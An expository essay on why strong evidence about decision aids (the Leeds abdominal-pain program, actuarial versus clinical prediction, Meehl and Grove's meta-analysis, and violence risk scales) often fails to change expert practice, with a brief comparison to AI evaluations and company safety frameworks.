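# Why strong evidence about decision aids fails to change expert practice

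## Decision aids and how their use is measured

A decision aid is any tool that gives an expert an estimate of what is likely in a case or advice on what to do about it. Examples include parole prediction tables, medical guidelines, surgical checklists and AI models that read scans. Since 1928 researchers have compared such aids with the judgment of professionals, and the aids have often done as well or better. Uptake, meaning whether anyone uses an aid or a research result in practice, has often lagged far behind the aids' performance in these comparisons.

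The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. A doctor filled in a form with the patient's history and examination findings, and the program calculated the probability of each of seven common diagnoses. In a 1971 trial on 304 emergency patients, its top-ranked diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported on a larger trial in eight hospitals. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before the computers were introduced and 65.3% afterwards, and the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst before surgery fell by half. Of the doctors who answered a survey after the trial, 94% wanted the system to be more widely available. Yet *Computer-Aided Diagnosis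 of Abdominal Pain* (Hasman, 1999) recorded that hospitals never adopted it on a large scale, and *Decision tools in health care* (Liu, Wyatt and Altman, 2006) described it as "scarcely used today".

### Aids that predict, recommend and remind

Some aids predict the probability of an outcome, and the expert has to decide what to do with that probability. An actuarial formula is a fixed rule, built from records of past cases, that turns facts about a new case into a prediction. For example, a formula might assign points for age and earlier convictions, with the total corresponding to a rate of reoffending. The Leeds program was also a predictive aid, as is an AI model that estimates a patient's risk from a scan using a rule that nobody wrote by hand.

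Guidelines recommend a course of action. The Ottawa Ankle Rules, for example, specify which injured ankles need an X-ray. The difference between predicting and recommending is partly one of presentation, since anyone can turn a probability into a recommendation by choosing a cut-off. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* calls a probability presented on its own "assistive" and a recommendation "directive". Researchers tend to assume that directive aids change more decisions, but the paper notes that hardly anyone has tested this directly.

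Checklists and pop-up messages remind experts of things they may already know, and when they work, they do so by preventing lapses. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use* includes a trial of pop-up reminders about the ankle rules in electronic medical records. Clinicians' notes were consistent with the rules for 93% of patients with the reminders and 62% without.

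Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition, for medicine. They count something as a decision tool only if it serves a health professional or patient, concerns a real individual patient, contains knowledge that helps to interpret that patient's data, and is provided before the decision. A printed sheet that explains what a blood test result means for the patient qualifies, but the test itself does not, because it gives a value without an interpretation.

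### Probability, error and chance

Suppose that 1,000 people come to a hospital with abdominal pain and 100 of them have appendicitis. Before anyone examines them, the probability that a given patient has appendicitis is 10%. Probability here means the frequency among similar past cases, which are called the reference class. Now suppose that an aid flags 90 of the 100 patients with appendicitis and 180 of the 900 without it. Of the 270 flagged patients, 90 have appendicitis, so a flag raises the probability from 10% to 33%. The other 180 are false positives, which means two-thirds of the flags are wrong even though the aid finds 90% of the cases.

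That 33% depends on how common appendicitis is among the patients. At a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 have it, the same aid would flag nine of them along with 198 others, so a flagged patient would have about a 4% chance of appendicitis. Hasman reports this problem with the Leeds program. Hospitals had different mixes of patients, so probabilities that were accurate at one hospital could mislead doctors at another.

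An aid can be accurate without making patients any better off. To find out whether an aid helps patients, researchers run a randomised trial, choosing by lot which patients' doctors get it, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and surgeons operate needlessly on 100 of them without the aid and 70 with it, a difference of 3 percentage points. Another 2,000 patients would have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved the result. Here the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. The method for computing it captures the true difference in about 95 of every 100 trials. With only 100 patients in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from roughly 5 points worse to 11 points better, and the trial could not rule out harm.

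Researchers sometimes randomly assign doctors, rather than patients, to use a decision aid or work without it, because a doctor who has learned something from the aid cannot unlearn it before treating the next patient without it. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes such a trial in Utrecht, in which 79 physicians in an anaesthesiology department treated more than 12,000 surgical patients.

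The eight-hospital study of the Leeds program compared results before and after the computers arrived, so other changes during that time may have contributed to the gains. Adams and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% when doctors had only the paper form, and to 64.8% when they had both the form and the computer. More than half of the gain therefore seems to have come from the form, which made junior doctors collect the right facts. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

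### From a published result to a better outcome

Evidence about an aid does good only if the expert hears of it, believes it, consults the aid in the case at hand, and follows the aid when it disagrees with her, and if the outcome then improves. Medical researchers often use a four-step version that Pathman proposed in 1996: awareness, agreement, adoption, and adherence. *Design Process and Utilization of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System* defines adoption as an intention to use the recommended practice, and adherence as how often experts do what the aid recommends, which an observer can measure.

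Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, collected 11 studies of 29 recommendations and found losses at every step, with median adherence of 34%. Moderate losses at each step can produce a figure that low. If three quarters of doctors get past each of four steps, 32% remain at the end. With recommendations about drugs, the largest losses came between adopting the practice and carrying it out, whereas with recommendations about medical management they came between knowing the advice and agreeing with it. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, extend the sequence to seven steps. In the last two, the patient must accept the treatment and then keep to it. They estimate that patients' adherence averages no more than 50%, so a guideline that every doctor followed could still lose much of its benefit.

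"Failure to change practice" can describe very different events. Liu and colleagues discuss a review of 100 randomised trials of computerised aids, about a third of which did not succeed, and list possible reasons. Clinicians may not have used the program because it was slow or their colleagues disapproved. The advice may have come too late or failed to convince them. Doctors may have accepted the advice but been unable to act on it, for instance because the drug cost too much. They may also have already been performing as well as their circumstances allowed, leaving the aid nothing to improve.

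A decision aid can improve an expert's choices only in cases where the two disagree. If a doctor would have made the recommended choice in 80 of 100 cases anyway and rejects the advice in the other 20, she has a seemingly good adherence rate of 80%, even though the recommendations have changed none of her decisions.

Even advice that doctors follow may leave patients no better off. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic* makes this point about rules that predict disease, and adds that a rule can help patients in ways other than improving accuracy, such as by changing when doctors act. This is why *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* treats an impact study, typically with a control group of clinicians giving usual care, as a separate stage after the accuracy check.

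### What counts as use

Estimates of how often experts use an aid vary widely with the method of measurement. Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, reviewed 39 studies of rules for deciding which injured patients need a scan or an X-ray. They separated what clinicians reported, whether patients' notes mentioned the rule, and whether the notes recorded clinical signs that suggested its use. For NEXUS, a rule about neck injuries, use was 7% by the clinicians' own report and 77% by the signs in the notes. Among emergency physicians, one study found no notes that mentioned the Ottawa Ankle Rules, while three others found clinical signs suggesting their use in a median of 77% of notes.

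These figures come from different studies, so some of the gap comes from differences between the doctors studied. But a careful doctor who has never heard of NEXUS will check an injured neck for tenderness and write down the result, and an auditor may count that as use of NEXUS.

Surveys more often overstate adherence than understate it. Adams, Soumerai and colleagues (1999), in *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines*, found ten studies that had measured the same practices both by asking clinicians and by a more objective method, such as checking records. Clinicians overstated their adherence in 87% of 37 comparisons, and the median excess was 27 percentage points. One likely reason is that people who know a guideline feel some pressure to give the approved answer. An error of that size can hide the effect of a campaign to change practice. Scott and Glasziou estimate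 that such campaigns result in 6% to 16% more patients receiving the recommended care. They also note that the estimate of one-third adherence to guidelines is based on self-reports, so the true figure may well be lower.

Trials can also overstate how readily doctors will use an aid. In the eight-hospital study, doctors obtained the Leeds program's advice in 75.1% of possible cases, but they operated the computer themselves in only 44.5% of cases. A research assistant did it for them in most of the rest. A hospital without such an assistant could not have counted on the same rate of use.

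### When leaving an aid unused is justified

An override is a decision that goes against the aid's recommendation. Overrides are justified if, over many cases, they lead to better outcomes than following the aid would have. A single case shows very little about whether they do. If a doctor overrides an aid 20 times, she might be right in 8 cases and the aid right in the other 12. She can truthfully describe eight patients for whom the aid was wrong, but if all the errors are equally serious, her patients would have done better overall had she always followed it. If some errors are more serious than others, they should count for more. A missed appendicitis usually does more harm than a needless operation, so avoiding eight missed cases might justify twelve needless operations.

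Some overrides easily pass this test. The Leeds program could choose only among the diagnoses on its list, and eight of the 304 patients in the 1971 trial had something else that needed urgent surgery, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. A doctor who recognised the cyst was right to ignore the program. Similarly, *Beyond the threshold* points out that a study that counts only adherence will record a failure when a physician has consulted a guideline and correctly judged that it does not apply.

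An expert who never consults the aid, by contrast, does not know whether she disagrees with it. She can reasonably consider how long the aid takes to use as well as how accurate it is. Hasman thinks the Leeds program took too much of doctors' time for so narrow a problem. It took five minutes per patient, and a doctor might see 15 to 20 patients a day, so using a program like it for all of them would have taken 75 to 100 minutes.

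He also observes that doctors usually feel certain already and see no need to check, but this is a much weaker reason. In one study he describes, emergency department residents were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were right. Doctors this overconfident cannot judge when they need help by how certain they feel.

### AI evaluations and safety frameworks

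An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, to inform decisions about the model. For example, a company might test whether a new model can break into computer networks before deciding whether to release it. In that respect an evaluation resembles a decision aid, and its results can fail to change practice in the same ways. The people making the decision may never see the result, may doubt it, or may receive it after the release date. They may also believe it and release the model anyway.

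AI evaluations resemble decision aids only in part. The Leeds program, in its later form, compared each new patient with records of 6,000 earlier patients whose diagnoses doctors had established. An AI evaluation usually describes one system, and there is no comparable set of records of past models, with known scores and consequences, for estimating the probability of harm. An evaluation also usually doesn't recommend an action. By the criteria of Liu and colleagues, it is closer to the blood test than to the sheet that explains the blood test.

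A safety framework, which is a company's published policy tying evaluation results to safeguards or release decisions, can supply part of what is missing. For example, it may state that the company will not release a model above a certain level of hacking skill without specified protections. Outsiders who can see the results can then recognise an override if the company releases a model above that level without those protections. Without such a commitment, a company that releases a model after a worrying result has not gone against any recommendation, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it weighed the result and had good reasons to proceed or ignored it. Judging whether an override was justified is even harder, because the test requires many cases, and these do not exist when a company makes few such decisions and the harms at issue may be rare.

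## Clinical judgment against formulas since 1928

A parole board decides thousands of similar cases and can find out within a few years how most of them ended, so it has enough cases to test overrides fairly. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to find out whether anyone could predict which released prisoners would violate parole. He took the records of 3,000 men from three prisons and noted 21 facts about each man, including his age, offence, earlier convictions and whether he had held a job. A man scored one point for every fact that put him in a group with a below-average violation rate, and his total was the prediction.

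Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points. Prison psychiatrists had also assessed the men using clinical judgment, which in this literature means a prediction that someone in any profession makes by weighing the facts mentally. By Recht's figures, one psychiatrist was correct for 85% of the men he expected to succeed and 30% of those he expected to fail, and a second was correct for 80% and 51%. A rule that predicted success for anyone with at least ten points was correct for 86% and 51%.

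Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count three psychiatrists and describe them as slightly better than the tally at predicting success and far worse at predicting failure. On either account the tally's lead was uneven, and about half of the men it marked as likely violators did not violate parole. But the psychiatrists could decline to make a prediction about doubtful men, and often did, whereas the tally made one for every man. Burgess also tested the tally on the same men whose records he had used to build it, which usually makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Grove and Meehl think the effect was negligible here, because the sample was large and Burgess had not tuned the weights to fit it.

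Some of the 21 facts were closer to opinions. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) describes "social types" such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well, a psychiatrist's verdict on the man's personality, and a classification of neighbourhoods in which Burgess's private notes set Black areas apart. Apart from a man's record of punishments, almost nothing in the score reflected his conduct in prison, so it could barely register reform. A formula can therefore be more accurate than the experts and still carry their prejudices, since people supply the facts that go into it. Illinois began using the tool in 1933, but no other state used anything like it until the 1960s.

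### Meehl's book and the studies behind it

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, along with further test scores, a personality inventory, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page form on which the student had described their siblings, hobbies, books at home and so on. They then interviewed the student themselves. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women, but for men the equation accounted for 8% more of the variation in grades.

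A 1941 study by Wittman had found a much wider gap. Her scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Grove and Meehl reproduce the results for 343 patients in five outcome categories. Weighting these by category size gives an accuracy of about 81% for the scale and about 45% for the psychiatric staff. Staff also judged the outcomes at a meeting, which probably inflated their figure. Because the scale used psychiatrists' impressions, its advantage seems to have come from how it combined them.

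Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, based his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* on the distinction between the kind of data and the way they are combined. A formula can use information from an interview, and a clinician can interpret a test score by intuition. In all but one of the about 20 comparisons available by then, Meehl found the statistical method at least as accurate as clinical judgment. He scored the remaining study for the clinicians, but a later critic corrected its statistics and the statistical method proved at least as accurate there too.

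Meehl's claim was narrower than many of his readers thought. Recht explains that it applies only when a question has a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and the clinician and the formula have the same information. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

### The 136 studies

The book prompted many new comparisons, and in the 1990s Meehl's colleague William Grove pooled their results in a meta-analysis. Grove and Meehl summarised it in 1996, and Grove, Zald and colleagues published it in full in 2000. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions about health or human behaviour. "Mechanical" covered any procedure that always gives the same answer from the same facts, from a single cut-off to early AI programs. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects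 as varied as parole, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy.

Grove's team left out studies in which the clinicians' predictions and the formula's covered different people. They also left out comparisons in which only the clinicians could decline to predict, unless the undecided cases could be treated as an intermediate level of certainty. They kept a study only if both sides had the same information, or if one side had all of the other's information plus more. The clinicians had extra information in most of the studies and the formula never did, which gave the clinicians an advantage.

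The team used the median difference from each study, so that each study counted once. Because some studies reported hit rates and others correlations, the team converted everything to a common scale and called a difference of 0.1 or more decisive. That corresponds to a hit rate of 60% against 50%, or a correlation with the outcome of 0.57 against 0.50. When hit rates are high, a smaller gap is enough, such as about 95% against 90%. Grove and Meehl admit that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

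By this standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 found the two methods about equal and 8 favoured the clinicians. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find fields in which clinicians did better, but the eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, and chance together with the clinicians' extra information could explain them. Clinicians' experience and years of schooling made little difference to how they fared against the formula.

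The 64 ties matter as much as the 64 wins. Since the clinicians usually knew more, a tie suggests that their additional interviews and files had added little accuracy. But it also means that a professional in one of those fields who ignored the formula lost no accuracy by doing so. Grove and Meehl would count ties in the formula's favor because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding by case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But their own figures include a case in which the clinician was cheaper. A commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour could interpret the same test in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20.

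Later meta-analyses have mostly agreed. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) studied predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods 13% more accurate in their most rigorous set of 48 comparisons. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of the comparisons, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023) puts the average advantage across several fields at 0.12 and calls it small but consistent. If that figure is on Grove's scale, the advantage is larger than it sounds, because it would raise a hit rate of 50% to about 62%.

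Medicine has supplied some exceptions. In the few direct comparisons, rules for diagnosing disease have seldom been better than doctors' own judgment, and often one method missed fewer cases while the other raised fewer false alarms. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies of predictions made in a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and found that doctors did better than scoring systems. Their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a prediction of death among patients who died divided by the same odds among those who survived, was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08). Both methods were only moderately accurate, and some of the doctors' lead could be self-fulfilling if they treated patients less aggressively once they expected them to die. Still, a result from 12 studies of one task is harder to attribute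 to chance than results from eight scattered studies, and it gave intensive care doctors evidence for trusting their own forecasts over a score.

### Why formulas do well

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success. In a group of people whose recorded facts are identical, some share q will reoffend. One common penalty for a forecast, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 otherwise. If everyone in the group gets the same prediction p, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. The best available prediction is therefore the group's reoffending rate, and records of similar past cases are the obvious way to estimate it.

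If 30% of a group reoffend, a formula that predicts 30% for everyone has an average squared error of 0.21. A clinician might instead predict 10% for half of the group and 50% for the other half. If her reasons are unrelated to who reoffends, her average squared error is 0.25, which is worse than the formula's. If she has noticed something missing from the records, and the two halves do reoffend at 10% and 50%, her error is 0.17, which is better than the formula's.

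The proof therefore applies only when the clinician and the formula have the same information. It cannot explain why clinicians who had more information than the formula used still failed to predict more accurately in most of Grove's studies. Those clinicians must have made poor use of what they knew, or the additional facts must have added little predictive value.

One well-documented reason formulas outperform clinicians is that clinicians are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality test profiles to rate patients as psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the test scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. When he tested the equations against those diagnoses, all 29 were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A clinician may weigh the same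 scores differently from one day to the next, while the equation always applies the clinician's average weights.

Grove and Meehl describe the gain as small but robust, replicated in 15 studies. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a more recent meta-analysis of such equations, shows that the gain varies across studies of medical experts. Nine nuclear medicine physicians judging heart disease did worse than their models by 0.07, while experts estimating IQ from inkblot tests did better than theirs by as much as 0.17. The size of the average gain is also uncertain, because *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) argues that earlier meta-analyses had not properly corrected for flaws in study design.

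The exact weights in a formula often matter little. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported in 1974 that even randomly chosen weights performed as well as weights modelled on the judge, and many studies have found that equal weights do well too. When most of the facts point the same way and overlap, different weightings rank people in much the same order. This helps explain how Burgess's crude tally could compete with psychiatrists. Careful weighting still helps somewhat. In Grove's meta-analysis, formulas with fitted weights did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well.

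Practice with feedback did not make judges as accurate as the formula either. In an earlier study, Goldberg told judges immediately whether each diagnosis was right. After 861 trials, they were still much less accurate than an equally weighted sum of four test scores.

### Seventeen objections

Grove and Meehl list and answer 17 objections they had heard from practitioners. Some practitioners said that they wanted to understand people or change their behaviour rather than predict it, and that treating a person as a number is degrading. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help, and that choosing a less accurate method for its warmth puts the practitioner's feelings ahead of the patient's welfare. Others objected that the important facts are qualitative or that probabilities are only estimates. Grove and Meehl answer that a clerk can code qualitative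 facts and that a clinician's own probabilities are also estimates. Two more objections were that group statistics do not apply to a unique person, an argument that became central to the dispute over violence risk scales.

They disagree with practitioners who say that both methods should play a part. An admissions committee cannot both accept and reject the same applicant, they argue, so one method has to prevail when the formula and the committee disagree.

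A stronger objection is that nobody has validated the formula in the practitioner's own clinic. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere could lose half of that advantage in a new clinic and still be ahead. They add that nobody has validated the local clinicians either. The first reply is convincing where the formula's lead is large. But in the fields where Grove found ties, any loss would put the clinicians ahead, and the Leeds program showed that probabilities from one hospital can mislead doctors at another. Formulas also become less accurate over time. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no general evidence on how fast this happens, but Recht cites more recent work in which predictive rules lose accuracy quickly, and he notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades.

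As a remedy, Grove and Meehl suggest having a trainee count the formula's hits and misses alongside the clinicians' for a few hundred cases. This is sensible, though a sample that size will reliably detect only a large difference. Suppose the formula and the clinicians disagree in 60 of 300 cases, and the formula is right in 36 of those. The formula would be 4 percentage points more accurate overall, but chance could easily produce that difference.

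Practitioners who say that the studies describe other, less able clinicians face the same difficulty. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies with five clinicians in each, where one or two of the 100 beat the formula, and point out that a clinician without a track record has no grounds for assuming she is in the top 1%. But a clinician who was right in 60% of her disagreements with a formula would need about 100 disagreements, or 500 cases if she disagreed in one case out of five, before her record began to rule out luck. Many clinicians who do beat the formula could therefore never prove it, and the far more numerous clinicians who wrongly believe they beat it would not find out.

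### The broken-leg exception

Meehl himself gave the best argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and a researcher then learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. She should ignore the equation. The broken-leg exception is a rare, certain fact outside the formula that justifies overriding it. Grove and Meehl accept that many different rare facts of this kind might together affect a sizable number of patients.

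Defenders of formulas deny that most clinical overrides resemble Meehl's example of a person in a hip cast. A hip cast is easy to see, and its effect on a person's plans is obvious. A parole board member who senses that a prisoner has changed may be wrong both about the change and about its effect on crime. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different.

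Grove and Meehl conclude that where a formula is more accurate overall, clinicians' departures from it are wrong more often than right. Suppose a clinician and a formula each predict a yes-or-no outcome in 1,000 cases, agreeing on 800 and disagreeing on 200. Both are right in 600 of the 800. Exactly one is right in each disagreement, so whichever is right in more than 100 of the 200 is more accurate overall. If the formula is right in 720 cases and the clinician in 680, the clinician was right in 80 of the disagreements and wrong in 120.

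But those 200 disagreements may be of two kinds. Suppose that in 30 of them the clinician has spotted a real broken leg, and she is right in 27. In the other 170 she has only weighed the usual facts inconsistently, and she is right in 53. Her overall record of 80 right out of 200 then hides the valuable overrides, and the outcome depends on which kind she gives up.

| Policy | Both agree (800 cases) | Broken legs (30) | Other disagreements (170) | Total right |
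|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides every case | 600 | 27 | 53 | 680 |
| Formula decides every case | 600 | 3 | 117 | 720 |
| Clinician overrides only for broken legs | 600 | 27 | 117 | 744 |
| Clinician departs from the formula except for broken legs | 600 | 3 | 53 | 656 |

The third policy is the best. It follows the formula by default and sets a high threshold for departing from it, and Grove and Meehl recommend it if research shows that such exceptions improve accuracy. The last row shows a danger they also foresaw, that clinicians who learn to distrust their broken-leg insights but keep weighing ordinary facts in their heads could become less accurate than before.

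In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had addressed whether real clinicians can pick out the 30. The studies they pooled mostly compared two sets of predictions, so they provide little evidence about what a professional does when she can see the formula's answer and would have to reject it deliberately. In the 64 studies that ended in a tie, the clinicians must have been right in roughly half of their disagreements with the formula, so some of them may have been good at choosing when to overrule it.

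### Why practitioners resisted

Grove and Meehl wrote that most professionals still relied on clinical judgment after 66 years of such findings, and they offered six explanations. Practitioners fear for their jobs, their self-image depends on the value of their skill, and they are attached to theories that add nothing to a prediction. They also see formulas as dehumanising, and many people dislike the idea of a computer outdoing a human mind. Later experiments on algorithm aversion examined a related feeling. The sixth explanation is poor education, which Grove and Meehl call "probably the biggest single factor". They thought perhaps two dozen American psychology departments gave their clinical students strong training in scientific proof, and that many practitioners had never heard of the controversy.

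They cite no survey for that ranking, and the evidence since then is thin. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, from 2020, describes a survey of clinical psychologists about whether they used mechanical methods. Some of the answers contradicted one another, which suggests that the respondents did not fully understand the term. This supports the idea that ignorance is common, but it also makes any count of psychologists who use formulas unreliable. It does not establish that ignorance matters more than the other five causes, or that better teaching would lead more practitioners to use formulas. The tutorial also gives another reason practitioners don't use them, which is that many have no sense that their decisions are falling short.

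Some people who knew the research well still resisted. The psychologist Robert Holt criticised Meehl's position for 40 years. In 1986 he agreed that clinicians who think they can predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer are foolish and at times unethical, but he maintained that he had been trying to mediate and to shift the focus of the debate. Recht accepts the finding about accuracy but objects to the conclusions drawn from it. He points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the scoring leaves out, and that the effect on the person involved matters more to that person than the average does. A professional who shares this view can know all 136 studies and still want to keep her discretion. But she would have to say which benefits she means, because an appeal to unmeasured benefits could excuse any override.

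Grove and Meehl also pass quickly over a simpler reason for the low use of formulas. One of the 17 objections is that most practitioners have no formula for the decisions they face. They reply that nobody can use a formula that does not exist, and that a clinic could build its own with little effort. The reply is fair as an argument about accuracy, but the objection may explain much of why practitioners rarely use formulas. Someone has to choose the outcome, collect the records, check the result and keep it up to date, and a clinician who sees patients all day has little reason to do this. Illinois employed people to do this work in its parole prediction office, including several of Burgess's former students.

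## Violence risk scales and the claim that group statistics do not apply to individuals

Courts and parole boards must judge how likely a person is to be violent when they decide on bail, sentencing, release or further detention. Violence risk scales are actuarial formulas for estimating that likelihood. An assessor scores the person on a fixed list of facts and looks up how often earlier offenders with similar scores reoffended. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) sorts violent offenders into nine categories, and Static-99 sorts sex offenders into seven. In the VRAG's data, 192 of 618 offenders committed another violent act after release. The rate rose from 0% in the lowest category (11 people) to 100% in the highest (nine people).

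The group-to-individual objection is the claim that nobody can learn anything useful about one person from statistics about a group. Practitioners had made it informally for decades before 2007, when the forensic psychology researchers Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke supported it with a calculation. Other researchers have cited their paper more than 300 times.

### One person in Wilson's formula

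Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, explained their method with a card game. Dealer deals Player one card from an ordinary pack, and Player wins unless it is a diamond. Dealer then puts the card back and shuffles. Player's chance of winning is 75%. They applied a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which gives a confidence interval for a proportion p observed in n cases:

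(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

For 10,000 deals, the terms containing z² are close to zero, and the interval runs from 74% to 76%. For 100 deals, it runs from 66% to 82%. For a single deal, Hart and colleagues set n to 1, which moves the middle of the interval to (0.75 + 1.921) ÷ 4.842 = 0.552 and increases the margin on each side to 0.434. The interval then runs from 12% to 99%. They concluded that Player cannot be highly confident of winning or losing any given deal.

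They then did the same with the VRAG and Static-99. In the table below, the third column shows their intervals for the VRAG categories as groups, and the last column shows what their n = 1 method gives for one member of each category. The fourth column comes from *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015), a reanalysis of the same data by two statisticians.

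| VRAG category | Reoffended | Group interval, each category alone | Group interval, using the trend | Interval with n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 11 | 0–26% | 2–6% | 0–79% |
| 2 | 6 of 71 | 4–17% | 5–10% | 0–83% |
| 3 | 12 of 101 | 7–20% | 9–16% | 0–84% |
| 4 | 19 of 111 | 11–25% | 16–24% | 1–86% |
| 5 | 41 of 116 | 27–44% | 27–35% | 3–91% |
| 6 | 42 of 96 | 34–54% | 40–51% | 4–93% |
| 7 | 41 of 74 | 44–66% | 53–67% | 7–96% |
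| 8 | 22 of 29 | 58–88% | 66–80% | 12–99% |
| 9 | 9 of 9 | 70–100% | 76–89% | 21–100% |

Hart and colleagues thought the data supported only three distinct levels of risk rather than nine, because the group intervals overlap. They called the results "virtually meaningless" for any one person because the intervals for individuals cover almost the whole possible range.

The conclusion about groups results partly from their method. They calculated each category's interval without using data from the other categories, although the rate rises from each category to the next. Imrey and Dawid fitted a curve through all nine categories and found five distinct levels by the same criterion. More data would separate them further.

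### Why n = 1 does not describe one person

In Wilson's formula, n is the number of people whose outcomes researchers observed. For category 5, n is 116, and it remains 116 when a court wants to know about the next person in the category. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, objected that the formula is meaningless with 1 in place of n. One person either reoffends or does not, so a sample of one can never show a rate of 35%.

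The formula also fails for a genuine sample of one. If the true reoffending rate is 20%, a person drawn at random has an 80% chance of not reoffending. In that case the formula gives an interval of 0% to 79%, which contains the true rate. If the person does reoffend, it gives 21% to 100%, which does not. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only 80% of the time.

The card game example also conflates uncertainty about the outcome with uncertainty about the probability. Player can't be confident of winning because a quarter of the cards are diamonds, but he knows the exact probability of winning because he knows what is in the pack. The interval of 12% to 99% would suit someone who didn't know what was in the pack and had to estimate the probability from a single game that ended in three quarters of a win, which is impossible.

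In their *Authors' reply*, Hart and colleagues conceded that their procedure had conceptual and statistical problems but maintained that these did not change the conclusion. They argued that if the margins of error for individuals were not large, then those margins were unknown or incalculable, which was just as unacceptable in a test that courts use.

Imrey and Dawid agree that nobody can calculate such margins from these data, and they show why. Suppose that 60% of a large category reoffend. Every member might have a 60% risk, or 60% of them might be certain to reoffend and the other 40% certain not to. Either way, if two members are picked at random, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. Researchers who observe one outcome per person therefore cannot work out how much individual risks differ within the category, however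 many people they follow. They would need repeated outcomes from the same people. Doctors can get these for migraines or epileptic seizures, but researchers cannot repeatedly release violent offenders to measure how often each one attacks someone.

But every other way of assessing risk has the same limitation. A psychiatrist who interviews the offender has no repeated outcomes for that person either, and cannot put a margin of error on her opinion. If courts required a narrow interval for each person's own risk, they would have to give up all risk assessment, including clinical judgment.

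### The argument from logistic regression

Cooke and Michie tried again in 2010 with logistic regression, a standard method that turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. They had psychopathy scores for 255 offenders and a record of whether each went back to prison for violence. To get a range for an individual, they borrowed a formula from ordinary linear regression, which predicts quantities such as height. The width of that range depends on the square root of

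σ² × (1 + 1/n + a term for how unusual the score is)

where σ measures how far individuals scatter around the average for their score. The 1 in the brackets stands for that scatter and does not shrink as the sample grows. Going from 100 offenders to 10,000 reduces 1 + 1/n from 1.01 to 1.0001, so the range hardly narrows. Cooke and Michie took this as proof that more data could not help.

The formula is right for heights because two people with the same predicted height can differ by measurable amounts. Reoffending, however, is either 0 or 1. The probability of reoffending determines the spread of the outcomes, so logistic regression has no separate σ to estimate. Imrey and Dawid conclude that the borrowed formula has no valid meaning for such outcomes.

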